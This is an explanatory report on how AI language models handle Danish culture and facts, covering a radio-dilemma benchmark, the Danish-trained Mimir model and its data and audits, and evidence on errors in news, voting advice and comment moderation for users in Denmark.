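The team gave each dilemma to several models without mentioning a test. Other models then split the replies and the guests' discussion into separate pieces of advice, for or against an action, and matched them. Two scores measure the agreement. Suppose the guests make eight suggestions and the model makes six. Three pairs match and agree, and in a fourth the guests recommend something that the model advises against:

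stated agreement = 3 ÷ (8 + 6) = 0.21

explicit agreement = 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75

average = 0.48

Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each averaged about 0.52. Odin Large, from the Danish company Ordbogen, scored 0.484, the lowest of the five models in the published ranking.

Stated agreement falls when a model makes suggestions that the guests hadn't thought of, so these numbers don't show that Mistral's model is the most Danish. If the model in the example added six more such suggestions, its stated agreement would fall to 0.15, even if all six were good advice. Mistral Small gave shorter and vaguer replies than the larger Mistral model, with phrases such as "you could consider", which probably raised its score. Even a perfect copy of the guests' list would get only 0.5 if each suggestion matched once, so an average of 0.568 is better than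 it sounds.

The study also had no American panel. Models agreed most with the guests on noisy neighbours, sleep and shared housing, where an American panel might well have given the same advice. Without that comparison, a low score could reflect foreign norms or just a different opinion about the dilemma. Kostiuk and colleagues plan versions of the dilemmas without the Danish details, so that people elsewhere can answer them.

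Three radio guests are also a narrow sample of Denmark. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the guests speak in public and may avoid unpopular opinions. Pooling their advice into one list hides how far they disagreed. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected many people's judgements on each of 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models matched people well only where most people agreed.

The work is part of Danish Foundation Models, a project that three universities and the Alexandra Institute, a Danish research and technology organisation, are running from 2024 to 2027. Kildebogaard (2026) reports in *Dilemmaer fra ”Sara & Monopolet” hjælper dansk AI-model* that the project is using radio programmes and the citizenship test to counter the American outlook of current models. According to the Centre for Language Technology's *Danish Foundation Models*, the University of Copenhagen's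 part includes benchmarks and later training that adapts models to Danish society.

So far, the researchers have published only a test based on the dilemmas and its results. They have not shown that training on the dilemmas makes a model's advice more Danish. If they train a model on the dilemmas, they will need to keep some back for testing.

### Should a model guess where the user lives?

Language is often a poor guide to a user's country. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses each language as a stand-in for its dominant culture, but notes that people write French in both France and Senegal, and that some Egyptians give their opinions online in English. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) cites linguists who argue that two people can share a culture without sharing a language, or the reverse.

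Danish is a better clue to a user's country than French or English, since most people who write it live in Denmark. But some live in Greenland, the Faroe Islands or northern Germany, where many rules differ. The clue is also missing when people in Denmark write to an assistant in another language, including Danes who use English at work. A model that relied on language alone would give the Polish rules to an electrician in Aarhus who asked about sick pay in Polish.

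Guessing a user's country can also lead to stereotyping. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) describes a tension between two errors. A model that always defaults to the majority makes other groups invisible, while one that adapts to a presumed identity may reduce people to clichés. For example, a Dane who asks for a bedtime story may not want one about bicycles and rye bread.

The objection is weaker for rules than for tastes. Sick pay depends on where someone works, whatever their background, so a model can reasonably assume Denmark when a question is in Danish, as long as its answer names the country. A reader in Greenland can then see that the answer may not apply. When the language gives no useful clue, the model can ask which country the user means. For a story or a dinner recipe, it usually doesn't need to guess the country.

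## Mimir: a small model trained on Danish data

SnakModel and the Basque models began as English-centric models that researchers then adapted. Mimir, which a Danish team released in August 2026, was instead trained from scratch on a mixture that was about a quarter Danish text. Its later version correctly answered 12.3% of the questions on Daisy, the test about Denmark's cultural canon, more than general models several times its size. Mimir differs from those models in so many ways that it is hard to attribute its score to any one difference.

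### The project behind it

Danish Foundation Models is a publicly funded project of the Alexandra Institute and the universities of Aarhus, Copenhagen and Southern Denmark. It also produced the test based on radio dilemmas. Its funding totals 30.7 million kroner, or about four million euros, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million*. Of this, 20.7 million covers 2024 to 2027, and 10 million comes from the state's research reserve for 2025. The partners want open models that Danish authorities and companies can use and inspect, and don't aim to compete directly with Google or OpenAI.

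The dictionary company Ordbogen also worked on Mimir, and two of the paper's five authors list it as an affiliation alongside their university.

The project's earlier models were adapted from existing ones. Danish Foundation Models' *Model Card for Munin 7B Alpha* describes one of the first, a version of Mistral 7B with continued pretraining on Danish Gigaword, a collection of about a billion words. Later Munin models start from Apertus, Mistral and Qwen.

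Computing power was a constraint. In the University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase*, the computer scientist Peter Schneider-Kamp recalls waiting up to five days for a single graphics processor. Mimir needed only eight graphics processors for just under three weeks.

### A model that skips ordinary pretraining

Danish has too little high-quality, freely usable text to pretrain a capable model in the usual way, so Schneider-Kamp and colleagues used HRM-Text. In this design, the model trains from the start on tasks and answers, which other developers save for instruction tuning. The model also runs the same layers several times before producing each token, which gives a small model more computation per token but no more parameters in which to store facts.

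The training mixture has 161 datasets and 70.5 billion tokens. English makes up 68.6%, Danish 24.7%, and paired Danish and English text 6.5%. The first version trained for 1.65 million steps of 262,144 tokens each:

1,650,000 × 262,144 ≈ 433 billion tokens

That is about six passes through the mixture and includes roughly 107 billion Danish tokens. SnakModel's continued pretraining used about a quarter as many Danish tokens, though Mimir's total counts much of the same text repeatedly.

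The team calls Mimir a one-billion-parameter model, but the full count is 1.78 billion. The smaller number seems to leave out the two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, which would hold about 0.8 billion parameters. Version 1.5 has the same design but more training, partly on new data aimed at failures the team had seen in the model.

### Where the Danish came from

These are some of the main Danish sources, with the number of tokens in each pass:

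| Source | Tokens (billions) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lærebogen ("The Textbook") | 8.32 | Requests and answers in Danish, repeated four times |
| dfm-dyna-instruct | 3.54 | Requests and answers in Danish |
| wiki-instruct-da | 0.99 | Requests and answers, apparently based on Danish Wikipedia |
| Dynaword exercises | 0.99 | Passages of openly licensed Danish text to complete or repair |
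| OpenHermes in Danish | 0.92 | Translated English instructions |
| DBC | 0.36 | Tasks based on material from a library organisation |
| Lex.dk | 0.31 | Tasks based on a Danish encyclopedia |

For the Dynaword exercises, the team took ordinary Danish passages and removed a stretch of words, garbled the text, shuffled the paragraphs or cut the passage short. The model had to restore or continue the original, so its training still included some running Danish text.

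DBC and Lex.dk supplied their material under agreements that don't allow the project to publish it. The team used the articles to generate questions and answers for training, rather than training on the articles themselves. These questions and answers make up only 0.95% of the training mixture, although an encyclopedia written by Danish experts is probably among its richest sources on Denmark.

Much of the remaining material came from a language model. Google's Gemma 4 31B generated the project's synthetic sets, and the team checked the results, keeping under a tenth of the examples in some categories and nearly all in others. Mimir's training combined texts by Danes, model-written exercises about such texts, and translated English instructions, so the model is not a clean test of native data.

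### The Danish text that developers can't use

Dynaword (Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) is the project's collection of openly licensed Danish text. It requires each source to have a licence that others can check. If a book is labelled "public domain", for example, the record should also say when the author died.

The collection had 4.8 billion tokens in 2025, and Danish Foundation Models' *Danish Dynaword* reports 6.78 billion for a later version. FineWeb's Danish part, which comes from web pages of uncertain legal status, has about 26 billion. Enevoldsen and colleagues left out the Twitter posts, web-crawl text and copyrighted film subtitles that had been part of Danish Gigaword. They also dropped a newspaper collection because its scrambled text no longer made sense. The remaining text heavily overrepresents legal documents and includes little social media.

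That is a poor balance for learning how people live. A model can learn the rules on sick pay from a statute, but hardly what guests bring to a confirmation. In the Norwegian experiments, newspapers and nonfiction books helped most with the language, but recent Danish ones are mostly under copyright. Danish copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so Martin Andersen Nexø's novels entered the public domain in 2025, and Karen Blixen's books will follow in 2033.

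Enevoldsen and colleagues tested the collection by continuing to pretrain Gemma 3 1B on it. Perplexity (lower is better) fell by 26% on fiction by Johannes V. Jensen but by only 8% on news from 2025. Open Danish text seems to prepare a model better for older literature than for the present day, although part of the difference may be that Gemma had less to learn about news.

Danish publishers object to AI developers taking their articles without permission. In June 2024, the Danish Rights Alliance, acting for publishers including Berlingske Media and *Jyllands-Posten*, demanded that Common Crawl, the largest web archive, delete their articles and stop collecting new ones. Common Crawl agreed. If the archive contains less Danish journalism, foreign developers who rely on it will have less to train on too.

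Researchers face legal risks. Enevoldsen and colleagues report that legal threats led to the removal of a leading Danish encoder, a model for analysing text. The Nordic Pile, a large Scandinavian text collection, was never released, presumably for copyright reasons. The Dynaword paper warns that even seemingly open datasets can contain copyrighted material, as the subtitles in Danish Gigaword did. Enevoldsen's claim in Aarhus University's *Danish Dynaword* that open data "completely removes the potential risk" of a model reproducing protected text is therefore too strong.

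Mimir's developers accept a somewhat wider range of data than Dynaword does. Besides open data, they accept material supplied by agreement and material covered by the European Union's exception for text and data mining by research institutions. Agreements like those with Lex.dk and DBC can provide newer Danish text without a dispute, but they have so far supplied very little of it.

### Reading the Danish results

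The first version of Mimir had the highest average score on ten Danish tests, ahead of models with up to nine billion parameters. The table shows seven of the tests and two averages, the second of which excludes the grammar tests. Munin-Apertus is the project's adaptation of Apertus.

| Test | Mimir v1 | Qwen 3.5 4B | Gemma 4 E2B, with reasoning | Munin-Apertus 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting ungrammatical Danish | 96.1 | 50.1 | 66.8 | 46.1 |
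| Correcting grammar | 85.6 | 42.6 | 23.4 | 42.1 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 66.8 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 49.9 |
| Translation into Danish | 53.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Following instructions | 63.9 | 73.7 | 81.2 | 53.0 |
| Everyday common sense | 53.7 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 81.5 |
| Daisy | 9.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| Average of all ten tests | 56.8 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 |
| Average without the grammar tests | 48.3 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 46.0 |

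Mimir's lead comes entirely from the two grammar tests. Without them, it falls slightly behind Qwen and Gemma, which are both larger. Its grammar scores probably reflect practice as well as good Danish. Judging by their names, two of its training sets consist of exercises like those in the tests, and some of its developers also created the tests. The result is still good for someone who wants a small program to correct Danish, but it doesn't measure knowledge of Danish culture.

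The common-sense questions are the Danish part of Global PIQA. Each question has two options, so Mimir's 53.7% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the team's run of this test seems unreliable. Qwen 3.5 2B scored 25.0%, far below guessing, while OLMo 2 1B, a small model that does badly on most other Danish tests, scored 75.0%. These two scores add up to exactly 100, as they would if one model always chose the first option and the other always the second.

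*Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) reports that Mimir also performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in Danish on the EuroEval leaderboard. As with Gemma 3 27B, a high rank there is weak evidence that the model knows Danish culture.

### Daisy scores

| Model | Daisy, exact match (%) | Correct answers out of 741 |
|---|---|---|
| Munin-Apertus 8B | 12.5 | 93 |
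| Mimir v1.5 | 12.3 | 91 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.8 | 80 |
| Mimir v1 | 9.6 | 71 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 8.5 | 63 |
| Munin-Mistral 8B | 8.4 | 62 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 7.3 | 54 |
| Munin-Qwen 9B | 5.4 | 40 |
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.0 | 0 |

These percentages aren't comparable with the original Daisy scores because Nielsen and colleagues gave partial credit. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.268 with partial credit, so its score doesn't show that it knows twice as much as Mimir.

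Mimir v1.5 answered 28 more questions correctly than Qwen 3.5 9B, which has five times as many parameters, and 11 more than Apertus. The lead over Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over Apertus could be.

Exact matching may also favour Mimir. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues shifted the training away from multiple-choice tasks and towards short answers that a program can check word for word. A model trained to give only a name or year will lose fewer points for adding a word. Scoring the same answers with the original rule, or having a person read them, would show how much of the lead comes from knowledge.

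### What caused the improvement?

The HRM-Text model in the last row has almost the same design as Mimir, but its developers trained it mainly on English tasks, and it didn't answer a single Daisy question correctly. The architecture alone therefore doesn't provide knowledge of Denmark. But HRM-Text can barely handle Danish, so the comparison can't show whether Mimir benefited most from encyclopedia tasks, open Danish text or translated instructions.

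Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the data. Mimir differs from Qwen and Apertus in its architecture, training text and type of training task. Version 1.5 added more training and new data aimed at known failures, so its gain of 20 correct answers over the first version has at least two possible causes.

The Munin models provide a little more evidence, since each can be compared with the model it was built from. Munin-Apertus did slightly better than Apertus and as well as Mimir v1.5, so a model needn't be trained from scratch to reach this level. Munin-Qwen got 23 fewer questions right than Qwen 3.5 9B. Featherless AI's *munin qwen3.5 9B* describes it as optimised for Danish, but better Danish evidently doesn't guarantee better recall of Danish facts. The model may also have learned to phrase correct answers in ways that exact matching counts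 as wrong.

Mimir's training data probably overlaps with Daisy's subject matter. Daisy's questions come from Wikipedia, and Mimir was trained on nearly a billion tokens of tasks that seem to come from Danish Wikipedia, and on tasks from Lex.dk. Some training questions may have covered the same facts in almost the same words. Training on an encyclopedia is a fair and sensible way to teach a model facts such as who designed the Panton chair, but it could raise the model's Daisy score without helping much with customs that no encyclopedia describes. Searching the training tasks for Daisy's questions and answers would show how large the overlap is.

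The overlap also makes Mimir's score of 12.3% look less impressive, because the model still misses about seven out of eight questions after six or more passes through material of this kind. It may be too small to hold so many rare facts. If so, the same data would help a larger model more, as Basque text did.

Three of Daisy's four authors also wrote the Mimir paper, and the fourth helped prepare the training data. This overlap is hard to avoid in a country with few researchers in the field, and others can repeat the test because the questions are public. Still, the developers knew the benchmark well when they chose the training data. New questions from people outside the project would be a fairer test. A stronger experiment would be to train the HRM-Text design twice, once with the Danish encyclopedia tasks and once with an equal amount of translated tasks.

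### Does Mimir reproduce its sources?

Schneider-Kamp and colleagues ran two audits to check whether Mimir copies protected text. The audits covered about 140 million training documents where copying might be a concern, including the tasks based on material supplied by agreement.

In the first audit, the team gave Mimir 1,000 ordinary prompts in Danish and English. Only two training documents shared a passage of 50 tokens or more with the output, and neither match came from a Danish prompt. The team then tried to provoke copying with 2,000 prompts that each contained the first 50 tokens of a training document, and 847 documents had matches of that length. The paper reports these as shares of all the documents, at most 0.015% in any category. That makes the result look better than it is, because the team prompted the model with only a small fraction of the documents.

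The second audit avoids this problem. It gave the model 64 tokens from each example and checked whether the next 64 it generated were identical to the original. They were in 5,562 of 136.6 million attempts, or 0.004%. Only 62 of these matches were coherent prose, and the only one with any literary character continued a traditional song full of repetition. Tasks based on material supplied under agreements produced 15 matches, none of them prose.

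The audits are good evidence that Mimir rarely repeats its sources word for word, although longer prompts or cleverer attacks might extract more. This matters to publishers and libraries considering an agreement. The audits don't address the overlap with Daisy, because a model can learn from an article who composed a piece of music without being able to recite it word for word.

### A small model with small ambitions

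Mimir's developers don't present it as a replacement for the largest assistants. In Lundgreen's article, Schneider-Kamp claims a lead for Mimir only among models of its size and says that ChatGPT is around 1,000 times larger. According to the paper, Mimir is limited as an assistant compared with the best models and trails Gemma 4 in mathematics and programming. It handles only Danish and English and has had no specific safety training.

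Anyone can download Mimir, use it commercially and run it on a laptop, so a Danish clinic or municipality could try it without sending data to a foreign company. But shrinking a model further may remove some of its local knowledge. schneiderkamplab's *DFM-Mimir-AWQ-FP4* describes a compressed copy of the first version that takes up a third less space. Its score for spotting grammatical errors hardly changed, but its Daisy score fell from 9.6% to 7.6%, a loss of about 15 correct answers. The team used only English test questions to calibrate the compression, and including Danish ones might have preserved more of that knowledge.

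Schneider-Kamp also says that even the largest international models often do poorly on the project's tests of Danish culture, but there are no published Daisy scores for the leading commercial models to support this. A Danish user who wants to know about the *Telegraph Galop* is still more likely to get a correct answer from a much larger assistant.

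## Harm to users in Denmark and other small countries

Danes who use AI mostly use large American assistants rather than small Danish models such as Mimir. Those assistants make mistakes about Denmark, but no study has measured whether cultural errors cause Danish users lasting harm, or counted how many Danes have missed a deadline, lost money or offended a host because a chatbot gave them information that applies to another country.

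The available evidence concerns related problems. Journalists and researchers have counted errors in answers about news and elections, and in software that looks for offensive comments. One experiment showed that AI suggestions change how people write, but it had no Danish participants. There are hardly any measurements to support fears about the Danish language and about dependence on foreign companies.

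### How many Danes use AI, and for what

In 2025, 37% of people in Denmark aged 16 and over used AI at least once a week, up from 17% a year earlier. Danmarks Statistik, the national statistics office, reports these figures in *Fordobling i andelen der bruger AI ugentligt* (2026), based on about 18,000 interviews. The share among women tripled to 36%, almost level with men. Two-thirds of 16- to 24-year-olds used AI weekly, compared with 11% of people aged 75 or over.

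Private purposes have overtaken work as the most common reason to use AI. In 2025, 34% of the population used it privately, up from 15% in 2024, and 17% used it for school or other education.

Surveys that ask about longer periods find more users. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 48% of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, the highest share in the European Union, where the average was about a third. Elbrønd's *The use of AI is increasing* (2026) reports that almost 62% of Danes had used it privately by December 2025 and 56% at work. In a smaller survey, Danmarks Statistik (2025) found that nine in ten users choose ChatGPT and 30% use Microsoft's Copilot.

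These statistics don't show how often Danes ask about Danish matters. "Private purposes" could mean polishing a birthday speech, where a cultural mistake is easy to spot, or asking about parental leave, where an error is harder to notice. Without a breakdown by topic, nobody can work out how many people get wrong answers about their own country.

### Errors in answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of how AI assistants handle news. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) lists Finland's Yle, Norway's NRK and Sweden's SVT among the participants, but no Danish broadcaster.

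Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to all four assistants in May and June 2025, usually in its own language. The questions began with a request to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. The table gives the share of answers with a significant fault, from EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025):

| Fault | All answers (%) | Lowest broadcaster (%) | Highest broadcaster (%) |
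|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant fault | 45 | 26 | 67 |
| Missing, wrong or misleading sources | 31 | 14 | 51 |
| Inaccurate facts or quotations | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| Too little context | 14 | 4 | 24 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 1 | 17 |

For someone who reads only the answer, the 20% of answers with inaccuracies matter more than the 45% with any fault. Gemini's poor sourcing also greatly raises the overall figure. 76% of its answers had a significant fault, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

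The EBU and BBC say in their full report that they did not design the research to compare languages or countries. So the claim in the EBU's press release that the problem is the same "regardless of language or territory" is only weak evidence against a special harm to small countries.

The differences between broadcasters are too large to be due to chance alone. Each team of journalists judged only about 120 answers. If the true fault rate were 45% for every team, chance would usually put a team's result between 36% and 54%, but the results ranged from 26% to 67%. The assistants may have done worse in some languages, but some teams may also have marked more strictly, and some broadcasters' websites may be harder for an assistant to search.

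One finding does suggest a disadvantage for users of other languages. Assistants more often gave no source links at all when they answered in a language other than English, which made those answers harder to check. The Georgian broadcaster also noticed that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though the question had asked for the broadcaster's own reporting.

The common questions show little about how well assistants cover Danish or Norwegian news, because most concerned world events, such as American tariffs and the earthquake in Myanmar. Broadcasters could add questions about national issues, but the headline percentages exclude them. The study is therefore fair evidence that many news errors have causes that affect users everywhere, but weak evidence about local news, where users in a small country would be most likely to be harmed.

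Some answers emphasised the user's region. Asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that the main target was the European Union. Each question named the broadcaster, which gave the assistant a strong hint about where the user lived.

Americans get many wrong answers about their own politics too. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Living in the country that dominates the training data therefore doesn't protect users from errors. The scoring differed from the EBU's, so the result doesn't show that Americans fare worse than Europeans.

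Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026, when it called for rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. Assistants have changed a lot since the test. The share of answers with significant faults had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's own two rounds of testing, published eight months apart.

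The EBU also fears that such errors will make people distrust all news. Danish surveys show no sign of that so far. The Reuters Institute's *Denmark*, a country profile from its yearly survey of news habits, puts trust in news at 55%, against an average of 37% across 48 markets. The Danish figure fell one point in a year, within the survey's margin of error.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's) with two established voting aids, which are websites that match a user's opinions to the parties' positions. Testers asked for the three parties that best suited each of 1,500 invented voters, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

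Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was above 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that, across all four chatbots, the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%.

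torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* contrasts the 56% result with opinion polls, which gave the two parties just over a third of the vote. But the 1,500 invented voters needn't resemble the Dutch electorate. If those two parties had suited half of them best, 56% would be nearly right. The chatbots also almost never mentioned some parties, including the centre-right CDA, even when a voter's answers exactly matched the party's positions. This finding is more telling because it shows an error whatever the mix of voters.

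Stephanie Brandl, Mathias Wessel Tromborg and Frederik Hjorth ran a similar test with the national research centre CAISA around Denmark's 2026 general election. They built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to an online candidate test and had several chatbots recommend a party to each voter. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

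The announcement gives no percentages, so the size of the error is unclear. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a Conservative candidate's answers could fit Liberal Alliance almost as well. A model's failure to ever put Venstre first is harder to excuse, since many of the fictitious voters must have had a Venstre candidate's answers.

Brandl notes that chatbots learn mostly from English-language sources, so nobody really knows how well they understand Danish politics. But ignorance alone doesn't explain which parties the chatbots chose. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest parties and has supplied several prime ministers, so plenty has been written about it. The Moderates and the Denmark Democrats were both founded in 2022, yet the chatbots favoured one and some never chose the other first.

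The researchers also had the models answer the candidate test themselves, and all landed at the centre or to the left of it. Training on local text may not remove this lean, since *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found it in NorskGPT, a model made for Norwegian, as well as in general models.

In Sweden, the models' political lean was too slight to link them to any one party. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared the positions of six models with those of the eight parliamentary parties on 97 proposals, scored from −2 to +2. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but by small margins. Claude, for example, was on average 1.48 points from the Social Democrats, 1.54 from both the Greens and the Centre Party, and 1.79 from the Christian Democrats. None of the differences between parties was statistically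 significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The language of the question can matter more than a model's political lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested nine models on the official booklets that Swiss voters receive before referendums, in the country's four national languages. The models' consistency across languages ranged from 50% to 98%. If the same holds in Denmark, a voter could get different advice by asking in English instead of Danish.

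### Is a chatbot's advice worse than no advice?

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) reports a more favourable result for Germany. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents and asked it to recommend a party. Following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to a party that shared their views. The benefit was largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. The recommendations were still biased, which Atkinson and Saproza call concerning.

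This result and the Dutch one can both be right because they use different baselines. The Dutch authority compared chatbots with tools built to match voters to parties. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini's advice with the choices people make without it, and people often pick a party for its leader, out of habit or for tactical reasons. A chatbot can therefore be a poor substitute for a voting aid but still help somebody who would otherwise know little about the parties. Danish voters can use a free candidate test instead, which weakens the case for asking a chatbot.

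People also vote for reasons other than party positions, such as trust in a local candidate, and a chatbot shouldn't treat that as a mistake to correct.

None of these tests followed actual voters. The Dutch and Danish researchers used invented voters, and Atkinson and Saproza calculated what would happen if people took the advice. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the civil-liberties organisation Liberties, found ChatGPT and Gemini unreliable before Hungary's election, but it didn't follow actual voters either. Whether chatbots have changed any votes in Denmark is unknown.

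### Finding offensive comments in Danish

Websites can use language models to find comments that break their rules. A model that understands Danish poorly could hurt users by leaving abuse in place or by removing harmless comments. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 3,289 Danish comments from Facebook and Reddit. Human annotators had marked 425 of them, about 13%, as offensive.

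The score is again F1, but here precision is the share of flagged comments that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive comments that the model flags. The best results were:

| Training and test data | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| No extra training, equal numbers of offensive and harmless comments | 0.74 |
| Extra training, equal numbers | 0.84 |
| No extra training, natural mix | 0.45 |
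| Extra training on the natural mix | 0.62 |
| Extra training on equal numbers, tested on the natural mix | 0.70 |

A developer who saw only the 0.84 score would expect too much. The last row is closer to real use. Its test set had 329 comments, about 43 of them offensive. With a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.67, the model found about 31 of the 43 and flagged about 15 harmless comments.

Most websites have a smaller share of abuse than this collection, and that makes false alarms a bigger problem. Adl Zarabi and colleagues cite research that found hateful posts to be 2% to 3% of those on Twitter on a typical day. Suppose 25 of 1,000 comments are offensive, and the model makes errors at the same rates as before:

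offensive comments found = 25 × 0.72 = 18

harmless comments flagged = 975 × (15 ÷ 286) ≈ 51

Nearly three out of four flagged comments would be harmless. A moderator could use the flags as a starting point, but a website that deleted every flagged comment would mostly silence people who had not been abusive.

Even these figures are optimistic, since they come from the best of many combinations of model and prompt. Some test sets were also small, with as few as 85 comments, so chance could move a score by several points. But the models date from 2024, and larger or newer ones would probably do better. The best comparable older system, a simple statistical classifier, scored 0.48 on a slightly different selection of the comments.

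Danish text again seemed to help. Among three much smaller models trained to sort comments, the one that had learned only from Danish scored 0.39 on the natural mix, compared with 0.31 for one trained on 104 languages and 0.23 for a Scandinavian model. This is weak evidence, because each score comes from a single test.

The study had no matching English test, so it can't show whether Danes get worse moderation than Americans. It also didn't examine what any platform removes. It measures a weakness in tools that a Danish website might use, but doesn't show that the weakness has harmed any Danish users.

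### AI suggestions and Western style

The clearest evidence that AI affects what people do, beyond giving them wrong answers, comes from an experiment on writing. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports that experiment, in which 118 people from India and the United States completed writing tasks that drew on their own culture, some with AI suggestions and some without.

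The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians. They also moved the Indians' texts towards Western writing styles, changing what the Indians wrote about as well as how they wrote. This is stronger evidence of harm than a benchmark score, because the researchers compared people who had the suggestions with people who didn't.

The experiment's result may not carry over to Denmark. Danish writing habits are probably closer to American ones than Indian habits are, so there is less difference to lose. Danes also do most of their everyday writing in Danish, and suggestions in Danish might change their writing differently. The experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts once the suggestions stop. Researchers could repeat it fairly cheaply with Danish writers, for instance by asking them to describe a confirmation or write to a manager about time off.

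### Will AI make Danish poorer?

Denmark's culture minister shares a broader version of this worry and wants to prevent AI from causing "linguistic impoverishment," according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forhindre 'sproglig forarmelse' som konsekvens af ai* (2026).

Danes might pick up English turns of phrase from AI-written text, use a narrower range of words, or switch to English because an assistant works better in it. These changes are all plausible, but no study has shown that AI has caused any of them in Denmark.

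Tests of Danish models give only indirect evidence of how the models affect people's writing. The DaKultur judges rarely objected to a model's Danish, but correct text can still be bland. A model that misunderstands purely Danish idioms such as *køre med klatten* is unlikely to suggest them to a writer. If many people accept its suggestions, these idioms could become rarer. Later models would then train partly on what those people wrote, which might reinforce the change.

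Researchers could look for changes in written Danish by comparing school essays or readers' letters from before and after chatbots became common. They could count the idioms, the number of different words, and the phrases borrowed from English. The cause of any change would be hard to establish, because English was influencing Danish through television, games and the internet long before ChatGPT.

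### Dependence on foreign companies

Danish dependence on American AI is easy to document, since nine in ten Danish users of generative AI use ChatGPT. The feared consequences are less certain. An American company could raise its prices, withdraw a service or change how its model answers questions about Denmark, and Danish users would have no say. Brandl adds that users can't inspect the information behind a chatbot's answer, which makes the answer nearly impossible to check.

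Open models provide some protection, because a company can't take back a copy that a Danish authority has already downloaded. Danish-built alternatives such as Mimir exist too, but they can't yet replace the largest assistants.

The most concrete Danish loss so far is at Avisen.dk, a digital news site that dismissed its entire staff after losing 70% of the traffic it got from other sites. The Reuters Institute reports that the company blamed an Apple update that made its pages load slowly and the launch of Google's AI Overviews, which answer a search query above the list of links. Its popular articles on subjects that stay relevant for years seem to have suffered most. This is the company's own account, and nobody has separated the effect of AI Overviews from that of the update.

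Losses like this could eventually make AI answers worse too. An assistant can only look up Danish facts that someone has published, and newspapers record much of the daily life that encyclopedias omit. Danish publishers are negotiating as a group over the use of their articles. After talks with Meta, Google and OpenAI stalled, they took OpenAI to court in February 2026. A ruling or settlement could bring them money for journalism, but a ban on using the articles might leave future models with less Danish text to learn from.

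### Do Danes gain more than they lose?

Danes have adopted these systems faster than almost anyone else in Europe, despite the errors. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), a summary of Eurostat figures, reports that 42% of Danish companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, the highest share in the EU, where the average was 20%. People and companies probably wouldn't keep using tools that mostly failed them.

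But heavy use shows only that people expect a benefit. In *Befolkningens brug af og holdninger til sprogmodeller*, an earlier population survey by the Danish engineers' association IDA, 20% said a language model had improved their productivity at work or in their studies by a fair amount or more. That is a substantial share for a new technology, though the figure relies on people's own impressions, and the models have improved since.

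Many of the benefits of language models have little to do with Denmark. An assistant that shortens a report or finds a bug in a program is useful even if it can't name the Danish composer of the *Telegraph Galop*. The errors occur on other questions, such as those about sick pay, customs or local history, so being better at programming doesn't help a user who acts on a wrong rule. The user may not notice the error, since models often state wrong answers confidently.

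Users' caution may limit the harm. Elbrønd reports that Danes' use of AI has almost doubled while their trust in it has stayed largely unchanged. People who check important answers elsewhere will catch some mistakes, but the survey doesn't show how many people check.

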